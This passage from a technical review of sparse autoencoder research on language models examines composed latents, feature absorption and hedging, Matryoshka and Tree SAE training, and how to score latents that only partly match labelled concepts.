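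The reverse mismatch can also occur, when the list contains a combination such as "striped belly" but the dictionary has latents for its parts. Klotz and colleagues add that several attributes, such as "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat", may share one latent for "yellow". That latent would have high recall for "yellow head" but low precision, because it also fires on yellow throats. Recovering this structure requires matching an attribute to several latents, which might include one for "yellow" and one for the body part.

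### A toy model with two colours and two shapes

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Evan Anders, Clement Neo and colleagues tested whether training produces composed latents. Their artificial data have four concepts, which can stand for two colours and two shapes. Each input contains one colour and one shape, and all four pairs are equally common. A small neural network compresses the four concepts into two dimensions, and the SAE trains on the compressed vectors. The network puts the two colours at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis.

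Separate and composed coding both need four latents here, so width favours neither. Anders and colleagues tried three versions of the data, with strengths between 0 and 1:

- When the colour and shape in an input always had equal strength, the SAEs strongly preferred composed directions, which lie on the diagonals between the axes. At one setting, only one of five training runs found even a single original concept.
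- When the two strengths varied independently, the SAEs found the diagonals even more cleanly, at nearly every learning rate and penalty they tried. A few runs found original concepts, but other runs at the same settings reached a lower loss with composed pairs.
- When 75% of inputs contained only a colour or only a shape, more SAEs found the original concepts, but not reliably, and no setting of the learning rate or penalty consistently helped.

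They expected the problem to shrink with larger sets, because $n$ colours and $n$ shapes form $n^2$ pairs but only $2n$ concepts. Chanin and colleagues' results on artificial data are consistent with this, since their SAE recovered four independent concepts perfectly when each often appeared without the others.

### Did the data single out the original concepts?

A commenter called Ali objected that the SAE had not failed. The SAE receives only the compressed vectors, and many sets of axes describe the same plane. If nothing in those vectors distinguishes the original axes, four diagonal directions describe the data just as well.

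Another commenter, Lawrence, argued that the data favoured the diagonals. When both strengths equal $A$, every input lies on a diagonal, and composed latents describe it with an L1 cost of $\sqrt{2}A$ instead of $2A$. He made a similar claim about the independent strengths, arguing that the diagonals are the main directions of variation. In fact, the variance of those data is the same in every direction, but the diagonals still have a slightly lower L1 cost. The table gives the average cost of an exact reconstruction for each version of the data, assuming that the network keeps the same right-angled arrangement. This calculation is not in the post or its comments.

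| Data | Separate latents | Diagonal latents |
|---|---|---|
| Equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Independent strengths, 75% of inputs with one concept | 0.63 | 0.77 |

With independent strengths, the saving is only 6%, and it doesn't come from firing fewer latents, because an input with unequal strengths needs two diagonal latents, just as it needs two separate ones. The diagonal latents also don't detect pairs cleanly. The latent between "blue" and "square" would fire on a blue circle whenever the blue is stronger than the circle, which is half the time.

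The version with single-concept inputs is the fairest test because those inputs lie exactly on the original axes. The data therefore identify those axes, and separate latents give a lower loss. SAEs that still found diagonals had probably got stuck in a poor solution. Demian Till, whose earlier post had prompted the experiment, made a similar point about the equal-strength data, where many runs failed to find even the diagonals that would have minimised the loss.

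Anders accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that the true features of the equal-strength data were not the ones he had claimed, and that the SAE therefore wasn't really learning composed features there. He also came to doubt that two sets of this kind were the best way to study the problem. But he didn't agree that any set of axes is good enough. Adding two diagonals in the toy model gives back an original concept, but an SAE trained on a language model might have separate latents for "the" in different contexts, and he didn't know how to get from those to a general latent for "the", if the language model has one.

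The experiment therefore supports the cost argument, but it is weak evidence that SAEs merge concepts that the data clearly separate.

### Breaking latents into parts

A composed latent's decoder direction may still contain the latent's parts. Leask and colleagues looked for these parts with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions instead of a language model's activations. The meta-SAE approximates each decoder direction as a sum of a few directions from a much smaller dictionary, whose units they call meta-latents.

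A meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents was trained on the decoder directions of the 49,152 latents in an SAE for GPT-2 Small. Each direction activated four meta-latents on average, so each meta-latent contributed to an average of about 85 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

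To test whether such breakdowns are informative, they gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for random guessing. The test is fairly easy because the four wrong options were random latents, so a hint about the topic would often be enough to identify the right one.

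A comparison with smaller SAEs gives better evidence that the parts are real. The meta-latents' directions closely resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstructions became only slightly worse. An SAE can therefore also find the parts in the activations, so they are not just a convenient way to compress a list of decoder directions.

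But the parts do not fully account for the latents, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in their decoder directions. Several parts of the Einstein latent would also fit Paul Ehrlich, another famous German scientist, so some of what distinguishes Einstein may be in the remaining 45%.

The "Einstein" latent also differs from "blue square" because Einstein was always a scientist and his name always starts with E, so the latent is a child of both concepts. If the dictionary has a general "scientist" latent that doesn't fire on "Einstein", this is absorption. A meta-SAE can't distinguish absorption from composition because it uses only decoder directions, and the difference depends on which other latents exist and when they fire.

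Finding "blue" inside the decoder direction of a "blue square" latent doesn't provide a latent that fires on blue things in general. To check coverage, one could build a detector that fires whenever any latent containing the "blue" meta-latent fires. Its recall would show whether those latents together cover the concept, but Leask and colleagues did not run this test.

Meta-SAEs can also influence how SAEs are trained. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trained a meta-SAE alongside an SAE for GPT-2 large and penalised the SAE for decoder directions that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. This lowered a measure of overlap between latents by 7.5%. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary SAE.

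### What the composition score measures

Bussmann and colleagues introduced a simpler measure of composition. For each latent, they find the largest cosine similarity between its decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and that of any other latent, and then average over all $M$ latents in the dictionary:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \max_{j \neq i} \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)$$

The reasoning is that latents with similar directions represent some of the same information, as "blue square" and "blue circle" do. *C2R* (2026), a paper on a newer training method, still uses this similarity to score composition.

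In the simplest cases, we can work out the score by hand. The table assumes that concepts have equal strength and are at right angles to each other, except in the toy model, where concepts from the same set point in opposite directions.

| Arrangement | Example of two latents | Largest cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | "blue" and "square" | 0 |
| Composition | "blue square" and "blue circle" | 0.50 |
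| Splitting | "comma" and "full stop", each including "punctuation" | 0.50 |
| Absorption | "punctuation" and "comma", which includes "punctuation" | 0.71 |
| Toy model, separate or composed | two neighbouring directions | 0 |

In the colour-and-shape example, composition raises the score, but splitting raises it equally and absorption raises it more. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) treats similarity between decoder directions as a sign of feature splitting. It also suggests that this similarity may depend more on sparsity, or on how well the language model performs with the reconstructions, than on the number of latents in use.

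A badly chosen L0 can also make decoder directions more similar. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on artificial data and measured the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. It was lowest when L0 matched the true number of concepts per input, and higher when L0 was too low or too high, because latents then mixed correlated concepts.

The toy model has the opposite problem, because its composed latents overlap no more than its original concepts do. Anders and colleagues found this when they added a penalty on cosine similarity to the training loss. One version left the composed solution unchanged, and another, which used absolute values, sometimes made latents collapse onto the same direction. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) includes approximate orthogonality in its definition of an atom, the supposed basic unit, but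 measures angles with a specially constructed inner product. Ordinary right angles don't identify the original concepts in the toy model. The average maximum cosine is best read as a measure of shared directions, whatever their cause.

### Artefact, computation or choice of unit

Composed latents have at least three possible explanations. They may be artefacts of the sparsity penalty, they may reflect conjunctions that the language model itself computes, or there may be no single correct choice of unit.

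If composition is an artefact, the model uses "blue" and "square" separately and only the SAE merges them. A latent could still fire exactly on blue squares. The sum of an input's components along $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ is 2 for a blue square, 1 for a blue circle or red square, and 0 for a red circle. An encoder that adds the two components and subtracts 1 will fire only on blue squares, even if the model has never combined the two facts. A linear probe for "blue square" can work the same way, so its success wouldn't prove that the model computes the conjunction.

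A model may need to represent conjunctions. If it represented a scene only as the sum of its colours and shapes, a blue square next to a red circle would have the same representation as a red square next to a blue circle. To tell the scenes apart, it must also represent which colour belongs to which shape, and a direction for "blue square" is one way to do so.

The geometry of the composed latent could help separate these explanations. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024) shows that, under its assumptions, the direction for a combination such as "red sphere" is a sum of the directions for its parts, each weighted by its cosine with the combination. If the parts are at right angles, the squares of the two cosines add up to the share of the combined direction that the parts explain. This share is 1 for $\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{s}$, but falls to 2/3 if the model adds a separate,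 equally strong direction for the conjunction.

A remainder alone would not prove that the model uses the conjunction, because it could be noise or belong to another concept. A researcher could then remove only the remainder and check whether the model's answers about blue squares change, much as Chanin and colleagues separated the first-letter direction from the rest of the "short" latent. If removing $\mathbf{b}$ or $\mathbf{s}$ changes the answers but removing the remainder does not, the latent is probably an artefact.

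The remaining explanation is that "blue square" and "blue" are equally legitimate units. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and cannot be broken down further, and they are unsure whether such a set exists. They recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task. Differences between training runs seem to support this explanation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. On Pythia-160M, the latents of different runs became less similar as dictionaries grew wider and as more latents were active.

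But longer training made the runs more similar, so incomplete training may explain some of the disagreement. The amount of disagreement also varies between studies. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of the latents in a GPT-2 Small SAE had a close match (cosine similarity above 0.7) in another SAE of the same size.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that one correct set of units could exist despite such differences. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed set of atoms, with non-negative strengths, and that the strengths can be recovered from the sum. They prove that no other dictionary that describes every input exactly can use fewer active units per input than the atoms do. If such a dictionary has fewer units in total than there are atoms, some inputs need at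 least twice as many active units.

The theorem requires every set of $K$ atoms to occur together, with strengths that vary enough that the resulting inputs don't all lie in a few lower-dimensional slices. The colour-and-shape example fails this condition because an input never has two colours and the strengths are fixed. Nine composed latents can therefore describe each input exactly with one active latent instead of two. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" varied independently, one latent would no longer be enough.

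Peng and colleagues illustrate the argument with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. The word "sidewalktree" would save this person effort until they had to describe a tree on its own. They would then need to add a word such as "nosidewalk", and separate words for tree and sidewalk would be simpler.

A second theorem covers real dictionaries, which have fewer latents than there are atoms and don't reconstruct their inputs exactly. If the SAE may use $K$ active latents and, for every pair of atoms, each often occurs without the other, a nearly optimal SAE recovers the most common atoms, and wider SAEs recover more of them. Many latents in small SAEs should then reappear in all larger ones.

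Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents. The median for principal components, which are the main directions of variation in the data, was 1%. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the choice of unit is entirely arbitrary, but about 30% of the smaller SAEs' latents lacked a match in at least one larger SAE.

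They call latents that mix several atoms "molecules", and one of their examples suggests that some molecules are artefacts of too strict a limit on the number of active latents. In SAEs for one of the models, at a width of 512, the best latent for texts that begin with "a" had a recall of 0.96 on texts that begin with "ab". At a width of 2,048, its recall was only 0.24 because another latent had combined "a" with "ab", and at 131,072 it was back to 0.95. The largest SAE allowed 128 active latents per input, while the two smaller ones allowed only 32. When the smaller SAEs also allowed 128, the dip in the "a" latent's F1 disappeared.

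These results seem to contradict those of Leask and colleagues, who describe latents in a large SAE as combinations of latents from a small one. Peng and colleagues do the reverse, describing latents in a small SAE as mixtures of latents from their largest one. So writing one set of directions in terms of another doesn't show which set is more basic. Another difference is that L0 stayed between 42 and 44 from 3,072 latents upwards in the dictionaries Leask and colleagues compared, whereas Peng and colleagues allowed more active latents in wider dictionaries in their main experiments.

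Whether latents merge also depends on the training loss. With an L1 penalty, a "blue square" latent incurs a smaller penalty than two separate latents however wide the dictionary is, which agrees with Dorrell's conclusion that enough width favours a latent for every distinct direction in the data. Peng and colleagues instead limit the number of active latents and otherwise consider only reconstruction error, so merging brings no further benefit once two active latents can reconstruct every coloured shape. If "blue" and "square" latents replace a "blue square" latent when a TopK SAE may use more active latents, the limit on activity probably caused the merger. If the "blue square" latent persists and its remainder affects the model's answers, the model more likely computes the conjunction.

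Nobody seems to have run that comparison on labelled conjunctions in a language model. Peng and colleagues used labelled hierarchies of prefixes, places and species, where a child always implies its parent, and an embedding of a whole text may be organised differently from the activations for a single token. Their results make the artefact explanation more plausible for some merged latents, particularly in very sparse dictionaries, but don't show whether a given "blue square" latent is an artefact.

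## Do newer training methods remove partial matches?

Newer training methods can lower absorption scores, in one comparison from 0.49 to 0.05, but nobody has shown that they increase the number of concepts a dictionary matches fully. Tied weights rule out the mismatch between encoder and decoder that absorption depends on. Nested dictionaries penalize absorption, and tree-structured ones let a specific latent fire only when its parent does. Nested training also makes a different fault more likely, in which one latent mixes several concepts and can fire where it shouldn't.

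### Tied weights

After absorption, the main latent's encoder subtracts the child's direction but its decoder doesn't. An SAE with tied weights can't learn this arrangement because it uses the same vector for a latent's encoder and decoder. On the four-concept data where an ordinary SAE shows absorption, an SAE with tied weights recovers all four concepts. It also recovers ten concepts represented in nine dimensions, but its reconstructions are then inexact.

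In both tests the child was present in only a fifth of the parent's inputs. A short calculation suggests that a more common child could still cause trouble. Suppose that two tied latents have vectors of length 1 and no offsets. They can reconstruct both the parent alone and the parent with its child exactly only if their vectors are $f_1$ and $f_2$ rotated by some angle $\theta$ between 0° and 45°:

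$$\mathbf{w}_1 = \cos\theta\, f_1 - \sin\theta\, f_2, \qquad \mathbf{w}_2 = \sin\theta\, f_1 + \cos\theta\, f_2$$

The average L1 cost is then

$$p_{10}(\cos\theta + \sin\theta) + 2p_{11}\cos\theta$$

This penalty is lowest at 0° if the child is rare, but at 45° if the child is present in more than about 41% of the parent's inputs. At 45°, one latent fires whenever the parent is present and the other fires only when the parent appears without the child, so neither is specific to the child. A small rotation away from the clean solution at 0° raises the penalty, so an SAE that gets close to that solution during training may stay there.

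Results from toy models don't show whether tied weights reduce absorption in a language model. Tying doesn't prevent composition, because a "blue square" latent can read and write the same sum of the "blue" and "square" directions.

### How nested dictionaries make absorption costly

Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs, which they named after Russian nesting dolls, to keep general latents in wide dictionaries. The latents have a fixed order, and training uses several dictionary sizes at once. For each size $m$ in a set $\mathcal{M}$, the first $m$ latents must reconstruct the input without help from the rest:

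$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and the auxiliary term keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive. Versions with an L1 penalty add that penalty at every size $m$.

The parent and child from the absorption proof show how this changes the incentive. Suppose that the smallest dictionary contains only the main latent and the full one contains both. On an input with both concepts, the smallest dictionary reconstructs $(1-\delta)f_1$, so its squared error is $1 + \delta^2$. Absorption therefore adds $\delta^2$ to the error, whereas in an ordinary SAE it adds nothing. It still lowers the L1 penalty, by $\lambda\delta$ at each of the two sizes, so the net change in the loss is

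$$\delta^2 - 2\lambda\delta$$

This is lowest at $\delta = \lambda$. With the coefficient of 0.00003 from the toy experiments, almost no absorption would remain, while an ordinary SAE would reach $\delta = 1$.

The same pressure discourages composition. In the example with three colours and three shapes, a level with six latents can reconstruct every input if each latent represents a single colour or shape, but if each represented a colour-shape combination, three of the nine combinations would have no latent.

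The protection against absorption depends on the level at which each latent joins the dictionary. If the parent and child join at the same level, absorption adds no error at any smaller size. The main Matryoshka SAEs of Bussmann and colleagues use sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, so more than half of the latents are in the last group, where a rare parent concept could easily end up with its children. Choosing the sizes at random for each batch would avoid fixed boundaries, but it gave similar or slightly worse scores in their tests.

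### Results on Gemma-2-2B

On artificial data with a tree of concepts, an ordinary SAE's parent latents stopped firing when a child concept was present, while a Matryoshka SAE's parent latents kept firing. Bussmann and colleagues then trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with other designs. The table gives their results at an L0 (average number of active latents) of 40. The last row instead comes from a separate pair of SAEs with 36,864 latents and an L0 of about 32.

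| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance of the activations explained | 70% | 72% |
| Variance of decoder directions explained by a meta-SAE | 42% | 55% |

The last row measures how much structure the latents share, so the lower value suggests less composition. The average maximum cosine similarity between decoder directions was also lower. Training took about 50% longer.

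The fall in absorption is large, but if these scores use the settings that *SAEBench* lists, which count ordinary misses as absorption, 0.49 is an overestimate. The 0.05 would then be more informative, because the main latents would fail to fire on at most about 5% of the words that the probe classifies correctly. That would be good evidence of high recall, but it would not measure precision.

*SAEBench* compares more than 200 SAEs of seven designs at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka was the only design whose absorption hardly worsened as width increased. Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight measures, mostly at an L0 between 40 and 200, but often lost this advantage above 200. Those five measures included tests of whether switching off a few latents removes one concept without disturbing others.

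Matryoshka training also worsened reconstruction. At an L0 below 100, Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven designs on how well the language model predicts text when given the reconstructions. *SAEBench* attributes the difference in scaling to feature splitting, which nested training discourages. All the SAEs trained on the same amount of text, so the widest ones had fewer examples per latent. Longer training might change the comparison.

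Absorption also worsened with width in the public Gemma Scope SAEs, which *SAEBench* tested at up to about a million latents on Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B. Using a bigger model or a much wider SAE therefore doesn't eliminate the problem.

Results on smaller models are less consistent. On GPT-2 Small, Dalili and Mahdavi found more first-letter absorption in Matryoshka SAEs than in TopK SAEs, whereas *Tree SAE* reports much less in Matryoshka SAEs. The two studies used different layers, sparsity levels and scoring settings, any of which could explain the contradiction. An advantage measured on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B may not hold on another model, so it would need to be tested there.

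### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents from general to specific but doesn't record which one is the parent of which. A Tree SAE assigns each latent either a parent in a lower layer or an empty root. If the latent has a real parent, it can fire only when the parent does:

$$f_c^*(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} f_c(\mathbf{x}) & \text{if } f_p^*(\mathbf{x}) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

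If the "starts with S" latent is the parent of the "short" latent, "short" can fire only when "starts with S" also fires. This rules out full absorption between the two, though the parent can still fire very weakly.

Each latent has only one parent, which limits the remedy. For example, "short" starts with S and is also an adjective. If the parent of the "short" latent is an adjective latent, the gate does not keep the "starts with S" latent active. Latents attached to the root have no gate.

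Earlier work identified parents by what *Tree SAE* calls activation coverage, the share of a child's firings on which the supposed parent also fires. The paper shows two ways in which this goes wrong:

- A latent that fires very often covers many others by chance. One latent fired on 20% of the test tokens with no clear meaning, and it had perfect coverage of many unrelated latents.
- A latent can also fire very weakly on unrelated text. Latent 1343 responds to time words such as "today" and "morning". It covers a latent for weekdays, but also one for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it has low activations on those words.

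*Tree SAE* therefore adds a reconstruction condition. It trains a probe to detect when the child latent fires, takes the probe's direction $\mathbf{d}_c^*$ as the child concept, and compares it with the decoder directions of both latents:

$$S = \min\left(\mathbf{d}_c^* \cdot \mathbf{d}_c,\; \mathbf{d}_c^* \cdot \mathbf{d}_p\right)$$

The score is high only if both latents help write the child concept. With latent 1343 as the parent, the weekday latent scores high and the political latent scores low. Reconstruction alone isn't enough either. A latent for number prefixes such as "mon" and "poly" aligned with the "Monday" concept slightly better than latent 1343 did, presumably because the tokens look alike.

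Training requires each layer to reconstruct the input together with the layers below it, as in a Matryoshka SAE, rather than computing this score. The paper proves, for one parent and one child under simplifying assumptions, that combining this reconstruction loss with the gate avoids the case where the parent is unrelated to the child. Training also moves inactive latents to parents that need more children, because a latent can't learn if its parent never fires.

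On GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents and an L0 from 32 to 80, Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and both did better than TopK. On composition, Tree SAEs scored slightly worse than Matryoshka but much better than the remaining designs. These scores are plotted without exact values. Tree SAEs also found many more parent and child pairs that met both conditions, but their gate and training loss are meant to produce such pairs, so this is weaker evidence than an outside test would give. Tree SAEs left more latents inactive than the other designs did.

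### When a latent mixes concepts

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Feature Hedging* that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, in which a dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated concepts. This happens because reconstructing both concepts roughly gives a lower error than reconstructing one exactly.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | sparsity penalty or limit | reconstruction error |
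| Latents available | one for each concept | none for one of the concepts |
| Relation between concepts | one implies the other | any correlation |
| Effect on weights | different in encoder and decoder | similar in encoder and decoder |
| Gets worse in | wider dictionaries | narrower dictionaries |

The simplest case is an SAE with a single latent. Chanin and colleagues used a parent concept present in 25% of inputs and a child concept present in 20% of those inputs. The latent's cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its similarity with the parent, in both the encoder and the decoder.

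A calculation that the paper doesn't include gives nearly the same result. For one tied latent with no offset or penalty, the direction with the lowest error lies at an angle $\theta$ from the parent, where

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2p_{11}}{p_{10}}$$

With $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$, the angle is about 13°, and the child's share is 0.24 times the parent's. Tied weights therefore don't protect against hedging. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help in this case either, because the child never appears without the parent, so including it doesn't make the latent fire more often.

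Precision falls when the second concept can also occur alone. In another experiment, concept 2 was present in 20% of inputs with concept 1 and in 10% of inputs without it. The latent for concept 1 included some of concept 2 when the L1 penalty was weak, but not when the penalty was a hundred times stronger.

Such a latent could have perfect recall for concept 1 but also fire whenever concept 2 appears alone, which happens in 7.5% of inputs. If every activation above zero counts, its precision is 0.25/0.325, or 0.77, and its F1 is 0.87. A latent for a parent concept that doesn't fire when a child concept is present, in a fifth of the parent's inputs, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89. A training method could therefore replace one fault with the other and hardly change F1.

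By the same calculation as before, the false firings would be about a third as strong as the firings on concept 1 alone, so a higher cut-off could remove them.

### Hedging in language models

To measure hedging in a real SAE, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents and continued training. They also continued training the original SAE on the same text. If an old latent contained part of a concept that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should move away from that concept. They measured how much of each old latent's change lay along the new latents and subtracted the amount expected from random directions. Absorption shouldn't affect this measure, because absorption changes the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder.

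On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far higher in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents than in wider ones, but it didn't reach zero even at 65,536. In a separate case study, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents came to represent style sheets in web pages. The original latent that lost the most of this direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use to link style sheets and other files.

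The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE have to work as narrow SAEs. The smallest level in the SAEs of Bussmann and colleagues has 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging was high. So the general latents that nested training protects from absorption are also the most exposed to hedging. Hedging could improve the reconstruction score in *Tree SAE*, because a parent direction that includes part of the child concept aligns better with that concept.

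For a parent and child, hedging adds some of the child's direction to the main latent's encoder, and absorption subtracts it. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave each level's loss its own weight. In a toy SAE with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level made the effects nearly cancel. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight balanced the effects for all of them, and the latent showed slight hedging with the most common child and slight absorption with the rarest.

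They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B, using ten random seeds for each setting. Giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved results on single-latent probing and feature splitting compared with both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs, and absorption remained low. Bussmann and colleagues had tried a weighting that favoured the full dictionary, which improved the language model's predictions but increased absorption.

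Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, also conclude that nested training leaves some latents redundant or composed. They retrain a Matryoshka SAE repeatedly, each time keeping the encoder directions of the latents that matter most for the language model's next-token predictions. After seven rounds on Gemma-2-2B, 197 latents were selected in both of the last two. SAEs built around these latents improved on several *SAEBench* measures. But the method selects latents for their effect on predictions, so it may keep latents that mix two concepts, since these can be very useful for predicting text.

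### Do fewer gaps mean more full matches?

A lower absorption score on first letters means that the latents for those 26 letters miss fewer words that start with their letter, or that other latents carry less of the first-letter information. It doesn't mean that the dictionary contains more concepts. To show an increase in full matches, a study would have to measure both precision and recall for many concepts.

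The nearest evidence from a language model comes from single-latent probing in *SAEBench*, which uses 35 classification tasks on subjects such as professions, sentiment and programming languages. Matryoshka SAEs did best at low L0, but all designs scored within a narrow range. The test also averages each latent's activations over a whole text, so a latent that misses some relevant tokens can still classify the text correctly.

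Results on artificial data give some support to nested training, since the best design in *SynthSAEBench* was a Matryoshka SAE. But the average F1 covers the concepts that the latents matched best, and this average could rise without any more concepts reaching both high precision and high recall.

Bussmann and colleagues also tested coverage directly on a language model trained on chess games, using the board properties of Karvonen and colleagues. They found no significant difference between Matryoshka and four other designs. Coverage scores were similar up to an L0 of 150, and above that Matryoshka did slightly worse. They suggest that the decline may be partly due to the language model, because 150 active latents is a large number for activations with only 512 dimensions. That doesn't explain why Matryoshka showed no advantage at lower L0, where every design performed best.

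The chess result shows that a design with much lower absorption on one task can have the same coverage on another. Nested training could still improve coverage in larger models, where absorption may be more common. The link between absorption and coverage would be easy to test on first letters in Gemma-2-2B, because the labels already exist and the Matryoshka latents probably have high recall. If their precision is also high, nested training has produced fuller matches for those 26 concepts, but if precision has fallen, some of the improvement in absorption came from hedging.

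## How much credit should a partial match get?

The credit a partial match should get depends on what the dictionary is for. The usual scoring rules give the same imperfect latent anything from 0.31 to 0.91, mostly because they differ on whether other latents may cover the cases it misses. For a headline figure, it is safest to score the best single latent and report any credit for pooling several latents separately. This recommendation is an inference from the studies below, not an established standard.

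### One imperfect latent

In a made-up example, a test set contains 1,000 words that start with S. The main latent fires on 700 of them and on 50 other words, so its precision is 0.93, its recall 0.70 and its F1 0.80. A linear probe recognises 940 of the S-words, including all 700 that the main latent fires on.

| S-words | Number | Where the first-letter information is |
|---|---|---|
| Main latent fires | 700 | in the main latent |
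| Absorbed | 180 | in 45 latents for particular words, four S-words each |
| Lost by the SAE | 60 | in the reconstruction error |
| Missed by the probe too | 60 | unknown, perhaps nowhere |

Each absorbing latent in this example covers four forms of one word, such as "short", "Short", "SHORT" and "short" with a leading space. Each accounts for 1.3% of the main latent's misses, and together they account for 60%. Real dictionaries can look much like this. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a case study of absorption in Gemma-2-2B's first-letter latents. A typical absorbing latent there accounted for about 1% of the main latent's misses, and all of them together accounted for 50% to 71%.

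Recall already depends on the reference. It is 0.70 against the labels and 700/940, or 0.74, against the probe. The second figure leaves out 60 words whose first letter the model may not represent, but the probe may also have missed a letter that the model does represent in some of them. The absorption rate is 180/940, or 0.19.

Recall can't replace the absorption rate. Across the SAEs that Zhang and colleagues tested, the absorption rate correlated at 0.95 with the misses that another latent covered, but at only 0.15 with all misses. Two latents with a recall of 0.70 may therefore miss the other 30% for different reasons.

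### Scoring the best single latent

If a match is scored by a pass mark, the result depends almost entirely on where the mark is set. The example's F1 is exactly 0.80, which easily passes the rule in *Tree SAE*, an F1 above 0.4. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, treat an F1 above 0.8 as a clear interpretation. The example fails that test, but would pass with one more correct firing.

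Karvonen and colleagues avoid a pass mark. Their coverage score finds the best F1 that any single latent achieves for each concept, and averages these over the list:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{i,\,t}\, F_1(i, t; g)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the list of concepts, $i$ a latent and $t$ the cut-off above which it counts as firing. The example contributes 0.80.

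A latent that carries no information about a concept can still score above zero on F1. If it fires on every input, its recall is 1 and its precision equals the concept's frequency $p$, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. For a concept present in a quarter of inputs, that is 0.4.

As a baseline, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a language model with random weights. The best of these had a coverage of 0.11 for chess and 0.27 for Othello, while the best SAEs on the trained models reached 0.48 and 0.52. In Othello, an SAE could therefore get about half of the best score from a model that had learned nothing. Othello properties are much more common, which probably explains some of the difference between the games. Up to 64 of the 128 listed properties can hold at once, compared with at most 32 of the 768 in chess.

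### Letting other latents fill the gaps

Karvonen and colleagues' second score, board reconstruction, pools latents. It has three steps:

1. On 1,000 training games, find every latent that has a precision of at least 0.95 for a given property, such as "there is a knight on f3".
2. On 1,000 other games, predict the property whenever at least one of those latents fires.
3. Calculate F1 for each board over all its properties, and average over the boards.

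The best SAEs scored 0.85 for chess and 0.95 for Othello, compared with 0.98 and 0.99 for linear probes. These SAE scores are far higher than the SAEs' coverage scores. Latents that each detect a property in only some positions could produce this difference, since each has a low F1 alone but together they find most cases. Some of the difference may also come from the averaging, because coverage gives every property equal weight, whereas a property that rarely holds has little effect on the average board.

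Applied to the single concept "starts with S", the rule gives an odd result. The main latent's precision of 0.93 falls just short of 0.95, so only the absorbing latents count. If they have no false positives, their recall is 0.18 and the F1 is 0.31. With 36 false positives instead of 50, the main latent would qualify too, and the F1 would be 0.92. Fourteen words thus decide whether the concept looks mostly missing or almost fully covered. (Karvonen and colleagues also vary the activation cut-off, and a higher one might rescue the main latent at some cost in recall.)

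Pooling the main latent with its absorbing latents would be more natural. If the absorbing latents have no false positives, recall rises to 0.88, precision to 0.95 and F1 to 0.91, but 46 latents now represent one concept.

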